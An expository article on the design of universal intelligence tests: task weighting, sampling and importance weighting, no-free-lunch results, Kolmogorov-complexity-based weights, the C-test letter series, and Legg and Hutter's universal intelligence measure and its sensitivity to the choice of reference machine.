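# Task distributions and sampling in universal intelligence tests

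## What a test of a whole class of tasks has to specify

A universal intelligence test measures how well an agent performs over a very general class of tasks. The agent may be a person, an animal, a computer program or a team of any of these. Ordinary evaluation in artificial intelligence measures skill at a single task, such as chess or translation. In the late 1990s a few researchers began to look for broader tests. They turned to the theory of computation for a description of "all tasks" that would not depend on what humans find natural or difficult.

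Nobody can run an agent on all tasks, so a universal test has two parts. The first is a definition, which covers far more tasks than anyone will ever administer. The second is a routine that gives the agent dozens or thousands of tasks and turns the results into a number. The survey *AI Evaluation* (Hernández-Orallo, 2016) calls the definition "aggregation" and the routine the "testing procedure", and lists separating them among the key issues in evaluating AI.

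Machine-learning researchers often compare their methods on the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets. They usually pick ten or twenty datasets, run a new method against some rivals and report which one wins. Readers take the result as a claim about machine-learning problems in general. But the method's inventors chose the datasets, the choice changes from paper to paper, and nobody has said how much each kind of problem should count. Hernández-Orallo observes that researchers who pick problems that suit their own method are in effect carrying out a best-case evaluation.

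### The aggregate

Write M for the task class, μ for a single task in it, and π for the agent, treated as a program that maps observations to actions. Running π on μ yields a result R(π, μ): 1 for a solved puzzle and 0 for a failure, say, or the total reward collected in a game. Chance may enter through the agent, the task or the measurement, so the definition uses the expected result E[R(π, μ)], the average over many hypothetical runs. Each task also has a weight p(μ), and the weights add up to 1. The aggregate is

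Ψ(π) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], summed over every μ in M.

Hernández-Orallo calls this average-case performance and writes it as Φ. The task class M and the distribution p together determine what the test measures, so two testers who use the same tasks but different distributions are measuring different things.

For example, let M contain 1,000 tasks of equal weight, 900 of them easy and 100 hard. Agent A solves an easy task with probability 0.9 and a hard one with probability 0.1, so its aggregate score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Agent B's probabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, so its aggregate score is 0.77. A scores higher under this weighting, but B would score higher if the hard tasks carried more than a fifth of the total weight instead of a tenth.

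Results can also be combined by taking an extreme instead of an average. Worst-case aggregation takes the lowest expected result anywhere in M, and best-case aggregation takes the highest. B scores higher in the worst case, 0.5 to A's 0.1, but A scores higher in the best case, 0.9 to B's 0.8. Computer scientists often prefer the worst case when they analyse an algorithm on paper, because it gives a guarantee. It also prevents a system from making up for failures on difficult problems with high scores on easy ones. Neither extreme needs task weights, which would help a universal test, but both fail to distinguish between agents when the class is very wide. The class of all possible tasks includes one that gives a result of 0 whatever the agent does and another that always gives 1, so every agent has a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1.

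Averaging also requires results on different tasks to be commensurate, meaning that a point on one task is worth as much as a point on another. Suppose R runs from 0 to 1 on one task and from 0 to 10,000 on another. With equal weights, the second task almost entirely determines the total. That may be right if both scales are in euros. Otherwise the tester has to normalise the results, which amounts to a second, less visible choice of weights, since multiplying R by ten on some task has exactly the same effect on the sum as multiplying its p by ten. Many machine-learning researchers distrust averages over datasets for this reason. Hernández-Orallo thinks the problem can be managed, for example by replacing error rates with the cost of each kind of error.

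### Why some weighting is unavoidable

A tester cannot stay neutral by giving every task the same weight if the class is infinite, because no such weighting exists. Hibbard (2008) concluded in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that if infinitely many tasks share a finite total weight, the weights must approach zero as the tasks grow more complex, and a finite number of tasks accounts for all but an arbitrarily small part of the aggregate. Equal weights are possible in a finite class, but they depend on what the tester counts as a separate task. If the tasks are small machines, several machines with different internal wiring may behave identically, and weighting every machine equally then gives some behaviours more weight than others.

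A deeper objection to equal weights comes from the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert and Macready proved the original result in 1997 for search problems. In these problems, an unknown function assigns each point of a finite set X a value from a finite set Y. A search algorithm looks up one point at a time, never the same point twice, and tries, for instance, to find the highest value quickly. If all functions from X to Y have equal weight, every algorithm performs equally well on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) illustrates this by comparing an algorithm that climbs towards higher values with one that moves towards lower values. On average, the first finds the maximum no sooner than the second.

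There are eight functions that assign 0 or 1 to each of three points. If a searcher sees a 1 at the first point, four functions remain possible. Two of them have a 1 at the second point and two have a 0, and the third point splits the same way. If all eight functions were equally likely at the start, the first value gives no information about the other two. A clever searcher works by using such information, so cleverness doesn't help here.

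The no-free-lunch result also holds for some non-uniform weightings. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition, which Everitt and colleagues call block uniformity: any two functions that take the same values the same number of times must have the same probability. In the example, the functions 100, 010 and 001 must be equally likely, while 000 may have any probability. All algorithms perform equally well on every measure if the weighting meets this condition; otherwise, some algorithm does better than another on at least one measure. For a uniform weighting over a restricted set of functions, the condition is equivalent to closure under permutation: shuffling the points of any function in the set must produce a function that is also in the set. Igel and Toussaint argue that problem classes of practical interest are unlikely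 to have this property, and that only a negligible share of all possible sets do.

Hernández-Orallo describes the theorems as applying only when M is infinite, which conflicts with the results above for finite X and Y. Everitt and colleagues report that in infinite and continuous domains, free lunches may or may not appear, depending on how one generalises the theorem. The practical conclusion still holds, because nobody believes that the problems people meet are as likely to be shuffled noise as to have a pattern.

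Hibbard extended the result from search to agents in settings such as games and mazes, where they do more than look up values. The tasks are finite-state machines. In each state the machine receives an action, returns an observation and a reward, and moves to another state. If all machines with the same number of states have equal weight, and no machine ever returns to a state it has left, every agent's aggregate score is the plain average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a strong learner and an agent that acts at random both score 0.5.

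For any state and action, the proof pairs machines that differ only in the reward they give for that action in that state. The agent behaves the same way in both machines until it gets there, since nothing has differed so far, and it never returns to use what it learned. Each reward value therefore occurs equally often at every step over the whole class. The ban on repeated states matters because an agent that could revisit a state might learn which action is rewarded there. Hibbard defends the ban with the second law of thermodynamics, by which the universe as a whole does not return to an earlier state. Living creatures cope because new situations resemble old ones, but weighting all machines equally removes that resemblance. Hibbard concludes that a useful weighting has to let agents predict the future from the past.

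### Program length as a source of weights

Several universal tests get their weights from algorithmic information theory, which measures the complexity of a single object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of the 64-digit string 0101...01, which has the short description "32 repetitions of '01'". A string of 64 coin tosses usually has no description shorter than the string itself.

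Program lengths depend on the language, so the theory uses one fixed universal computer, able to run any program, as the **reference machine**. For example, a program that prints the first thousand primes needs only a few bits on a machine with a built-in command for prime numbers, but must include a routine for testing divisors on a machine without one. The **Kolmogorov complexity** K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on the reference machine. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program written for one machine can run on another with an emulator placed in front of it. This constant hardly matters for very long objects, but it can dominate K for short ones. Hibbard shows how to build, for any chosen task, a reference machine that gives that task nearly all of the weight.

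Another drawback of K is that no algorithm can compute it. Running more programs may reveal shorter descriptions of x, but some programs never halt, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will eventually output x. **Levin's Kt** avoids this problem by counting running time as well as length. A program's score is its length in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs, and Kt(x) is the lowest score of any program that outputs x. For example, if a 20-bit program outputs x in 2^30 steps and a 35-bit program does so in 2^10, the first is shorter, but the second has the lower score, 45 against 50. A finite search can find Kt, because once a program has produced x with score c, no program that is longer than c bits or takes more than 2^c steps can score lower. This makes Kt considerably more practical than K for a test that generates its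 own items.

The **universal distribution** gives an object of complexity K a weight of about 2^−K. An object with K = 10 gets roughly 1/1,024, and one with K = 20 gets roughly a millionth. Feeding the reference machine with coin tosses produces the same distribution, up to a constant factor. The chance of tossing a particular 10-bit program, for example, is 1/1,024. In this sense the weighting is uniform over programs rather than over their outputs.

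Everitt and colleagues defend the universal distribution on the ground that, if some unknown program generated the problem, ignorance about the program is a more natural starting point than ignorance about the problem. A uniform weighting over functions puts nearly all its weight on functions that are close to random and have no structure to discover, while the universal distribution gives more weight to structured functions without favoring any particular kind of structure. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, similarly argue for a universal bias under which a learning algorithm can succeed on all structured problems.

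This case for simplicity has limits. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out only block-uniform weightings, so they give no reason to prefer a simplicity weighting to the many others that remain. For optimisation, Everitt and colleagues prove that a free lunch exists under the universal distribution, but also that, under weak assumptions, no computable algorithm does much better than random search. Hibbard raises a further objection, specific to intelligence tests. Occam's razor favours short programs as answers, but a test uses programs as questions, and longer programs tend to pose harder questions, which arguably deserve more weight. Weights can keep growing with program length only if the class is finite, which is one reason Hibbard suggests setting a minimum and maximum length.

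### From the aggregate to a score

Once M and p are settled, the tester must choose the n tasks that there is time to run. Taking the n tasks with the largest weights covers as much of p as possible, but developers can predict the selection and prepare for exactly those tasks. In the extreme case, they could write what Hernández-Orallo calls the "big switch", a program that recognises which known problem it is facing and plays back a stored solution. Random sampling is safer. If the tester draws tasks with probabilities equal to p, the mean result is an unbiased estimate of Ψ, meaning that it would equal Ψ on average over many repetitions of the test.

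The sampling distribution q may also differ from p. A tester might want more hard tasks than their weight would bring in, because a strong agent solves nearly all the easy ones and its results there are uninformative. Hernández-Orallo (2017), in *From Tasks to Tests*, names diversity, difficulty and discriminating power as grounds for choosing items. The score then needs a correction known as importance weighting, in which each result counts p(μ)/q(μ) times:

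score = (1/n) · Σ R(π, μ) · p(μ)/q(μ), summed over the n tasks drawn.

A task drawn twice as often as its weight p warrants counts half as much each time, so the sampling probability q cancels in expectation. Owen (2018) stresses in *Monte Carlo* that q must be positive wherever p is if the method is to work for any pattern of results. A task that can never be drawn contributes nothing to the score, and reweighting cannot correct for this. Unequal weights also make the estimate noisier. In one of Owen's examples, a simulation with 10,000 draws, a single draw carried 43 per cent of the weight.

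Stratified sampling divides the class into groups, called strata, whose total weights are known. The tester draws a fixed number of tasks from each stratum and averages the strata's mean results using those weights. *Further Variance Reduction Methods* (Haugh, 2017) shows why this helps when the number of draws from each stratum is proportional to its weight. The variance of a randomly drawn result is the average variance within strata plus the variance between the strata's means, and fixing the number of draws from each stratum removes the second part.

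The size of these effects can be calculated for Agent A, whose true aggregate over its 1,000 tasks is 0.82, when there is time for 50 tasks, each attempted once. In a plain random draw, the number of hard tasks averages 5 but varies between tests with a standard deviation of about 2, which adds variation to the score. The standard error, the typical distance between score and aggregate, is the square root of 0.82 × 0.18 / 50, or about 0.054. If the tester fixes the draw at 45 easy tasks and 5 hard ones, the score varies only with A's successes and failures within each stratum, where the variance is 0.09. The standard error then falls to the square root of 0.09 / 50, or about 0.042.

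If the tester draws 25 tasks of each kind, to learn more about the hard ones, and reports the unweighted mean, the expected score is 0.50.

| How the 50 tasks are chosen | How the score is computed | Expected score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | Plain mean | 0.82 | 0.054 |
| 45 easy, 5 hard | Plain mean | 0.82 | 0.042 |
| 25 easy, 25 hard | Plain mean | 0.50 | 0.042 |
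| 25 easy, 25 hard | Easy results × 1.8, hard results × 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.054 |

The score of 0.50 is a good estimate of the aggregate for a class in which hard tasks carry half the weight, and its standard error is as small as any in the table. But the intended aggregate is 0.82, and adding tasks would only make the estimate of the wrong aggregate more precise. This mismatch can also reverse a ranking. On the same 50 tasks, agent B's expected score is 0.65, well above A's, although B's aggregate is lower.

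Reweighting corrects the score from a balanced draw of 25 easy and 25 hard tasks. Each result is multiplied by its group's share of the class divided by that group's share of the sample. The factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for easy tasks and 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for hard tasks. The corrected score again estimates 0.82, with the same standard error as plain random sampling, but the tester now knows A's success rate on hard tasks to within about 0.06 instead of 0.13.

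Repeating tasks is a poor substitute for drawing new ones. If the tester uses the same 50 attempts to run 5 randomly drawn tasks ten times each, the standard error rises to about 0.115, because the result depends heavily on whether a hard task is among the five. Hernández-Orallo makes the same criticism of machine-learning experiments, which commonly use 20 problems with ten repetitions each, although 200 problems run once would be more informative.

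The same distinction has since been applied to language model benchmarks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, applies explicit statistical models to benchmark results. According to the trade news site ExecutiveGov, it distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across a broader population of similar questions. In the terms used above, the same list of questions can be the whole class M or a sample from a larger class, and the uncertainty of the score depends on which the tester means.

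Readers of a universal test, or of a score from one, can therefore ask which tasks are in the class, what weight each task has, and which tasks the testing procedure draws, with what probabilities. They can then ask whether the score estimates the aggregate that the test defines, which agent A's score of 0.50 does not.

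## Letter series sorted by difficulty in the C-test

The C-test was the first intelligence test built from algorithmic information theory. José Hernández-Orallo and N. Minaya-Collado presented it in 1998, and Hernández-Orallo returned to it in 2000 in *Beyond the Turing Test*. As in many IQ tests, the subject sees the start of a letter series and has to give the next letter. The C stands for comprehension. The two papers define intelligence as the ability to comprehend, which means finding the predominant pattern in what one has seen.

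Psychologists usually find out how hard an item is by giving it to a sample of people and counting how many solve it. *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* (Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2012) argues that this does not work for machines. There is no normal population of machines to sample, and a programmer can write a program that fails the easy items and solves the hard ones. In the C-test, difficulty is a property of the series itself, so the tester can calculate it before anyone takes the test.

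### From programs to letter series

The reference machine that generates the series is a very small computer with only a few basic instructions. The tester searches systematically through the machine's programs and gives each series a difficulty h equal to its Kt. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo describe h as basically the number of instructions in the shortest program that generates the series.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) restates the case for Kt as a measure of difficulty, which is based on the effort of finding a solution. A solver who doesn't know where to start could try all programs, giving the short ones more running time. Levin's universal search does this, and finds a program of l bits that runs for t steps after at most about 2^l × t steps. The logarithm of this bound is l + log t, the quantity that Kt minimises. Difficulty therefore reflects the effort of a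 blind search, which doubles with each extra bit. People do not search blindly, so only an experiment can settle whether Kt also predicts what they find hard.

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) includes three of the items. The series a, d, g, j has difficulty 9. Its rule is to write a letter, move three places along the alphabet and repeat, so the answer is m.

The series a, a, z, c, y, e, x has difficulty 12 and consists of two interleaved series. The letters in the odd positions (a, z, y, x) run backwards through the alphabet, wrapping from a to z. The letters in the even positions (a, c, e) move forward two places at a time. The eighth letter belongs to the forward series, so the answer is g. A program for this series must track two letters and change them by different amounts, which makes it longer than the program for a, d, g, j.

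The example at difficulty 14 is c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d, with the answer d. It may contain a misprint. If there were a second b after the first, the series and its answer would form the groups c, a, b, b; d, b, c, c; and e, c, d, d, with every letter moving forward by one from each group to the next.

### Keeping only unquestionable series

In any puzzle of this kind, several rules can fit the letters shown. "Move three letters forward each time, but make the fifth letter q" fits a, d, g, j just as well as the intended rule. The C-test excludes such rules by considering only "projectible" patterns, which explain every letter without exceptions. The tester then keeps a series only if it is **unquestionable**, meaning that no program of similar length fits the visible letters and continues them differently.

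Hernández-Orallo gives an example of each outcome. The series a, b, c, a is acceptable at low difficulty because every short program that fits it continues with b. The series a, b, b, c, c is unacceptable because two programs of about the same length fit it but continue it differently. One writes the first letter once, the second twice and the third three times, so the next letter is c. The other writes a single a and then every letter twice, so the next letter is d. A subject who answers d has understood the series as well as one who answers c. A sixth letter would rule out one of the two programs, so lengthening an ambiguous series can make it acceptable.

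This filter is part of the definition of the task class M, so the tester never draws a series that fails it. It also reduces the influence of the reference machine, because a pattern that is much simpler than the alternatives on one machine will probably be simpler on another. But the machine's design still matters for programs of around ten instructions. For instance, a built-in command for writing a letter twice would shorten one of the two rules for a, b, b, c, c and might make the series acceptable. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that their constraints minimised the problem without completely solving it.

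### The score and the draw

Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, writes the score of a subject π as

I(π) = Σ h^e · HitRatio(π, h), summed over the difficulties h.

HitRatio(π, h) is the share of the N series of difficulty h that subject π continues correctly. The tester chooses the exponent e, which sets how much each difficulty counts. With e = 0, all difficulties count equally. With e = 1, the series at difficulty 14 count twice as much as those at difficulty 7, and with e = 2, they count four times as much.

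Suppose a test has series at each difficulty from 7 to 14. Subject P solves every series up to difficulty 10 and none above it, while subject Q solves half the series at every difficulty.

| Exponent | P's score | Q's score | Highest possible score |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = −1 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| e = 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| e = 1 | 34 | 42 | 84 |
| e = 2 | 294 | 462 | 924 |

P and Q tie when all difficulties count equally. Otherwise, the sign of e determines which scores higher, and algorithmic information theory does not fix the value of e. Hernández-Orallo discusses a similar pair of subjects, with equal totals but different strengths, and leaves the choice to the evaluator, depending on their interests. An **agent response curve**, which plots the hit ratio against difficulty, keeps the information that a single total hides.

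The score fits the general form of an aggregate in which each series has a weight p proportional to h^e divided by the number of series in M with difficulty h. The tester uses stratified sampling with the difficulties as strata, drawing N series from each difficulty with equal probability and applying the factor h^e afterwards. The score divided by its highest possible value is an unbiased estimate of the aggregate for any e.

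Hernández-Orallo (2015) points out in *C-tests revisited* that series can be drawn uniformly within each difficulty because each difficulty has a finite number of them. The machine has finitely many programs of a given length, and the program that generates a series is also the solution the subject has to find. In games and other interactive tasks, however, infinitely many tasks can share one short solution, so it is impossible to draw uniformly from them.

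Dividing the series by difficulty also keeps the test balanced. The number of possible programs multiplies with each added instruction, so a uniform sample from the whole pool would probably consist mostly of the hardest series. In slides for their 2010 paper, Hernández Orallo and Dowe describe the exercises as coming from a universal distribution, which doesn't quite match the formula. Like the C-test, a universal distribution gives equal weight to series of equal complexity, but its balance between difficulties depends on how the machine encodes its programs. In the C-test, the tester sets that balance explicitly through e and the range of difficulties.

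### What happened when people took it

The experimenters gave people series of difficulty 7 to 14. According to Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, series below 7 looked trivial and those above 14 were very hard even for the test's designers. People solved fewer series as the difficulty rose, and their C-test results correlated strongly with their results on IQ tests.

Both the 2014 note and *C-tests revisited* later described the hit ratio in these results as "very small from difficulty 8 on", but the 8 is most likely a slip. The graph in *C-tests revisited* runs from difficulty 7 to 14. If people had failed nearly everything from 8 upwards, the results at seven of the eight levels would have given almost no information about them, and a strong correlation with IQ would be hard to explain.

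The fall in hits is the more interesting of the two findings, because difficulty values calculated on a toy computer, without any data about people, roughly predicted which series people would fail. The correlation with IQ is weaker evidence that the test measures intelligence, because results on many other difficult tasks also correlate with IQ, as Dowe and Hernández-Orallo acknowledge. They also describe the experiment as the work of amateurs in this kind of testing.

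### A program of 960 lines

Five years after the C-test appeared, *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) reported a result that undermined it. The program was about 960 lines of Perl and started as an undergraduate project that took a quarter of a semester. It recognised each question by its format, and a small change in the format made it fail. It checked each series against a short list of common kinds, including arithmetic progressions, geometric progressions and Fibonacci series. For questions about missing parts of words, it searched a list of 25,143 words.

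The program had no routine for matrices, pictures, codes or odd-one-out questions. When it could not handle a question with n options, Sanghi and Dowe gave it 1/n of a point, the average score from guessing. They also retyped most of the questions into a form it could read.

The program's mean score over twelve IQ tests was 96.27, close to the human average of about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. The program did well on tests that emphasized mathematics and patterns, and badly on those that required general knowledge and language.

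The mean depends on how the tests are weighted. Eight of the twelve were Eysenck tests, on which the program averaged about 105.5, while on the other four it averaged about 78. Counting the Eysenck tests as one source among five would lower the mean to about 83. The program was therefore less of an all-round match for people than its mean of 96.27 would lead one to think, but series completion, the only skill the C-test requires, was one of its strengths. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo report that it solved some C-test series of high difficulty and could score slightly better than people overall.

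Drawing fresh items at random does not help against Sanghi and Dowe's program, which could pass tests it had never seen. It worked because series puzzles tend to come from a few familiar families, and the same formula solves both old and new members of a family. Because the weakness is in the task class, no sampling distribution over that class can remove it. In the survey of AI evaluation, Hernández-Orallo argues more broadly that testing specialised systems evaluates the researchers who designed them more than the systems themselves.

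A developer could also beat the C-test in a more general way, by running the same search through short programs that the tester uses to measure difficulty. The search would look for the shortest program that prints the visible letters. Because the test contains only unquestionable series, the next letter that program printed would be the right answer. *Bounded Kolmogorov Complexity Based on Cognitive Models* describes a related system that looks for simple patterns within a cognitive model with limited computational resources. The system solved 28 of the 38 number series in an IQ test.

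It is debatable whether such a search counts as cheating. It could find any computable pattern given enough time, which is a reasonable description of inductive ability. The Perl program could find only the patterns on its list, but a score on series of difficulty 7 to 14 may not distinguish the two.

Hernández-Orallo accepted most of the objection. The 2010 paper with Dowe concedes that C-tests are not universal and perhaps capture only a part of intelligence. The 2012 paper describes the Perl program as a "fatal torpedo" to the research plan, but maintains that the link between IQ exercises and the theory of inductive inference survived. It attributes the problem to the correlation with IQ, which was found in people and does not carry over to machines. People who are good at completing series tend to have high general ability, so a series test gives some evidence of a person's other abilities,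 but a machine can have this one skill and no others.

The remedy was to widen the task class. Hernández-Orallo had already outlined tests of other abilities in 2000, and had suggested presenting the exercises one at a time and revealing the right answer after each guess, perhaps with rewards and penalties. This format would let testers examine subjects who cannot understand written instructions. *Twenty Years Beyond the Turing Test* (Hernández-Orallo, 2020) reports that tests based on algorithmic information theory had seen very limited use. In 2026, Hernández-Orallo published a successor to the C-test that uses language models as reference machines.

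A letter series requires no planning, even with rewards, because the subject's answer doesn't affect what comes next. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on environments that respond to the subject's actions.

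## Legg and Hutter's weighted sum over all computable environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into a single definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They expressed each part of that definition mathematically. They saw the C-test as closely related to their measure, but limited to cases where the subject only watches and predicts.

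### Agents, environments and rewards

The environment sends an observation and a reward, the agent replies with an action, and the cycle repeats. The agent π is any rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. It can be a program or a person pressing buttons. The environment μ is a similar rule for the next observation and reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter chose rewards because a tester cannot explain a task in words to a dog, or to many machines. They acknowledge that a low score may only mean that the subject never found out what the task was.

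In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the environment tosses two coins in each cycle and the agent guesses the number of heads. A correct guess earns a reward of 1. With fair coins, the best policy is always to guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an agent that keeps track of the results can do better by changing its guess.

Adding up rewards raises the question of when they should arrive. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per cycle, while another explores for 80 cycles at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 per cycle. After 100 cycles the first has 90 points and the second 36, but the second overtakes it after 640. The usual solution is to discount later rewards by a fixed rate per cycle. With a discount factor of 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter rejected this because any fixed horizon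 is too short for some task. They admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1, so the value of an agent in an environment is simply its expected total:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1.

The task class M contains every environment of this kind whose probabilities a computer can calculate. Coin tossing qualifies, because the probabilities are computable even though the outcomes are unpredictable. The universal intelligence of π is

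Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over every μ in M.

Legg and Hutter's sum adds up an agent's result V in each environment μ, weighted by the universal distribution, 2^(−K(μ)). K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, defined so that no program may be the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the weights from summing to more than 1.

Legg and Hutter check the formula against some simple agents. An agent that records which action brought the most reward after each observation should beat one that acts at random. It still cannot learn to alternate between two actions, because that requires remembering its own last move. An agent with a longer memory can, but it may fail in an environment modelled on a playground slide. Resting at the bottom gives a small reward in each cycle, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives 16 times what resting would give in the same cycle. Alternately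 climbing and sliding earns more than five times as much as always resting, but an agent has to look two steps ahead to see this. Each improvement should raise Υ. The chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it excels at one complex task but fails at almost everything else.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that no computer can run, gets the highest possible score. It treats every computable environment as a hypothesis with a starting weight of 2^(−K), updates these weights as evidence comes in, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

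*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that Υ ignores how much computation an agent uses, which Legg and Hutter intended. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. They would even accept an enormous table of stored answers as intelligent if it succeeded in enough environments.

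### Why simple environments count for more

An infinite class of environments needs unequal weights, and Legg and Hutter base theirs on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. IQ tests rely on the same principle. The accepted continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same numbers gives 58. Legg and Hutter want agents that apply the razor correctly to score higher on average, so simpler environments must carry more weight. They halve the weight for each additional bit in an environment's program because a bit has two possible values.

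The qualifier "on average" is needed because a good guess can still fail. In another of their examples, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player will be saying yes, but a yes in the thirteenth round gets the player shot. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might survive. This game belongs to M, and the better reasoner scores lower in it. But the game would normally need a longer program than the same game without the trap, so it has less influence on Υ.

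Legg and Hutter also separate complexity from difficulty. A complex environment may give the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so an agent that does nothing performs perfectly. They agree that the complexity of the simplest good solution is a natural measure of difficulty, but they weight each environment by its own complexity because Occam's razor applies to hypotheses about the whole environment, including parts that don't affect the reward. Hernández-Orallo later based the weights on the length of the solution instead.

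### Why the formula is not a testing procedure

Legg and Hutter state that Υ is a definition and not a practical test. They compare it to defining a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every regularity, so statisticians run a finite set of checks. If passing those checks were the definition, a patterned sequence constructed to pass them all would count as random. Legg and Hutter therefore prefer to keep the strong definition and look for better tests of it.

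Calculating Υ directly requires K, which is incomputable. Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with Levin's Kt, as in the C-test, or with Schmidhuber's speed prior, which also accounts for running time.

The sum also has infinitely many terms, so any test has to use a finite sample. Legg and Hutter mention working through the programs from short to long, resetting the agent's memory each time so that it cannot learn the order. They also suggest generating programs at random and weighting each result by program length. The right weighting depends on how the tester generates the programs. If the tester uses coin tosses, a program of l bits already turns up with probability 2^(−l), so weighting its result by 2^(−l) would count length twice.

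Even a single environment may take forever to run, because V adds up rewards over an endless series of cycles. The total is limited to 1, but the rewards can arrive at any time. One environment may give nearly all of its reward by the tenth cycle, while another gives nothing for a million cycles and then gives 1. No stopping point therefore suits every environment in M. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe conclude that a feasible test needs environments that react immediately.

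They also require environments that discriminate between agents, and many in M do not. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call an environment that always gives the full reward "heaven" and one that never gives any reward "hell". Both have very short programs on any ordinary machine, so they are probably among the most heavily weighted environments in the class. Each adds the same amount to every agent's score, so they don't affect the ranking, but in a finite test they use up time and give no information.

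### How much weight short programs carry

Critics often object that Υ gives nearly all its weight to a few trivial environments. This is true if the reference machine has one program of each length. The 1-bit program then has half the weight, the 2-bit program a quarter, and so on. Programs of up to 10 bits have 1,023/1,024 of the weight, so an agent that failed in every environment with a longer program would lose at most a thousandth of a point.

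A machine may have many programs of the same length, as Hernández-Orallo showed in the 2014 note on the C-test. Each program's weight halves with every added bit, but the number of programs can almost double, so the total weight of all programs of a given length falls slowly as length increases. Suppose programs consist of 4-bit characters, and one of the 16 characters marks the end. Each character before the last has 15 options, so there are 15^(n−1) programs of n characters, each with a weight of 16^(−n). Adding a character multiplies the number of programs by 15 and divides the weight of each by 16, so the total falls by only a sixteenth.

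| How the machine encodes programs | Weight on programs longer than 10 bits | Length by which half the weight is used up |
|---|---|---|
| One program of each length | 0.1% | 1 bit |
| 4-bit characters with an end marker | 88% | 44 bits |
| 12-bit characters with an end marker | 100% | about 34,000 bits |

Hernández-Orallo expresses the decline as a geometric series with a base of 1.0625 for 4-bit characters and 1.000244 for 12-bit characters. A base of 1 would mean no decline. The note's formula applies these bases to each bit, but counting the programs justifies them only for each character, so the true decline is even slower. The decline cannot stop altogether, because the weights would then add up to infinity.

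Each long program still has little weight. With 4-bit characters, a 44-bit program has a weight of about one in 18 trillion, but there are 577 billion of them, and together they have 3.3 per cent of the total weight. This calculation assumes that every program describes a different environment. In reality many long programs duplicate shorter ones, and each environment counts only once, at its shortest length, so the true share of long programs is smaller. Still, the standard objection depends on a detail of the machine that the definition does not specify.

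Hernández-Orallo's own objection is that easy problems should not count for more than hard ones. If K measures difficulty, easy problems do count for more under any of these encodings, though with 12-bit characters the difference is hardly noticeable over short lengths.

### A different score on every reference machine

Under the invariance theorem, changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant. Suppose that constant is 20 bits for two machines. For an environment with K = 1,000, a 20-bit shift changes K by 2 per cent. But Υ weights each environment by 2^(−K), so the same shift changes the weight by a factor of 2^20, or about a million.

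The ranking of agents can change because the weights do not all change by the same factor. Suppose environment X has K = 5 on the first machine and 25 on the second, while Y has 25 on the first and 5 on the second. One agent succeeds only in X and another only in Y. On the first machine, the X specialist scores about a million times as much from this pair as the Y specialist, and on the second machine the ratio is reversed.

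Hernández-Orallo explains why the invariance theorem, which works well for complexity, does little to limit the effect of the choice of machine on a probability distribution. Objects with small K have most of the weight, and the constant can change their order. A universal distribution can also approximate any computable distribution as closely as one likes. Hernández-Orallo therefore calls the choice of 2^(−K) a "metadefinition" that can produce virtually any performance measure, depending on the machine. For example, Hibbard's method of building a machine that favours one chosen task could turn Υ into little more than a chess rating.

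Leike and Hutter showed how strongly the choice of weighting can affect scores, using a slightly different version of Υ with discounted rewards and a somewhat larger class of environments. They rely on the fact that a universal weighting remains universal if most of its weight moves to a single environment, as long as every other environment keeps some. In their simplest example, 99.9 per cent of the weight goes to an environment where the first action leads either to heaven (maximum reward forever) or to hell (no reward forever). An agent whose fixed first action happens to be the right one scores above 0.999, and an agent whose fixed first action is wrong scores below 0.001, whatever either does afterwards.

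A second construction gives every agent the same score. For agents that live for m steps and have two possible actions, Leike and Hutter build a machine on which every program starts with m extra bits, one for each step. A 1 switches the agent's two actions at that step. Every pattern of extra bits has the same weight, so any choice by the agent has the same effect as a coin toss. The result is much like the no-free-lunch theorems, although the weighting is universal.

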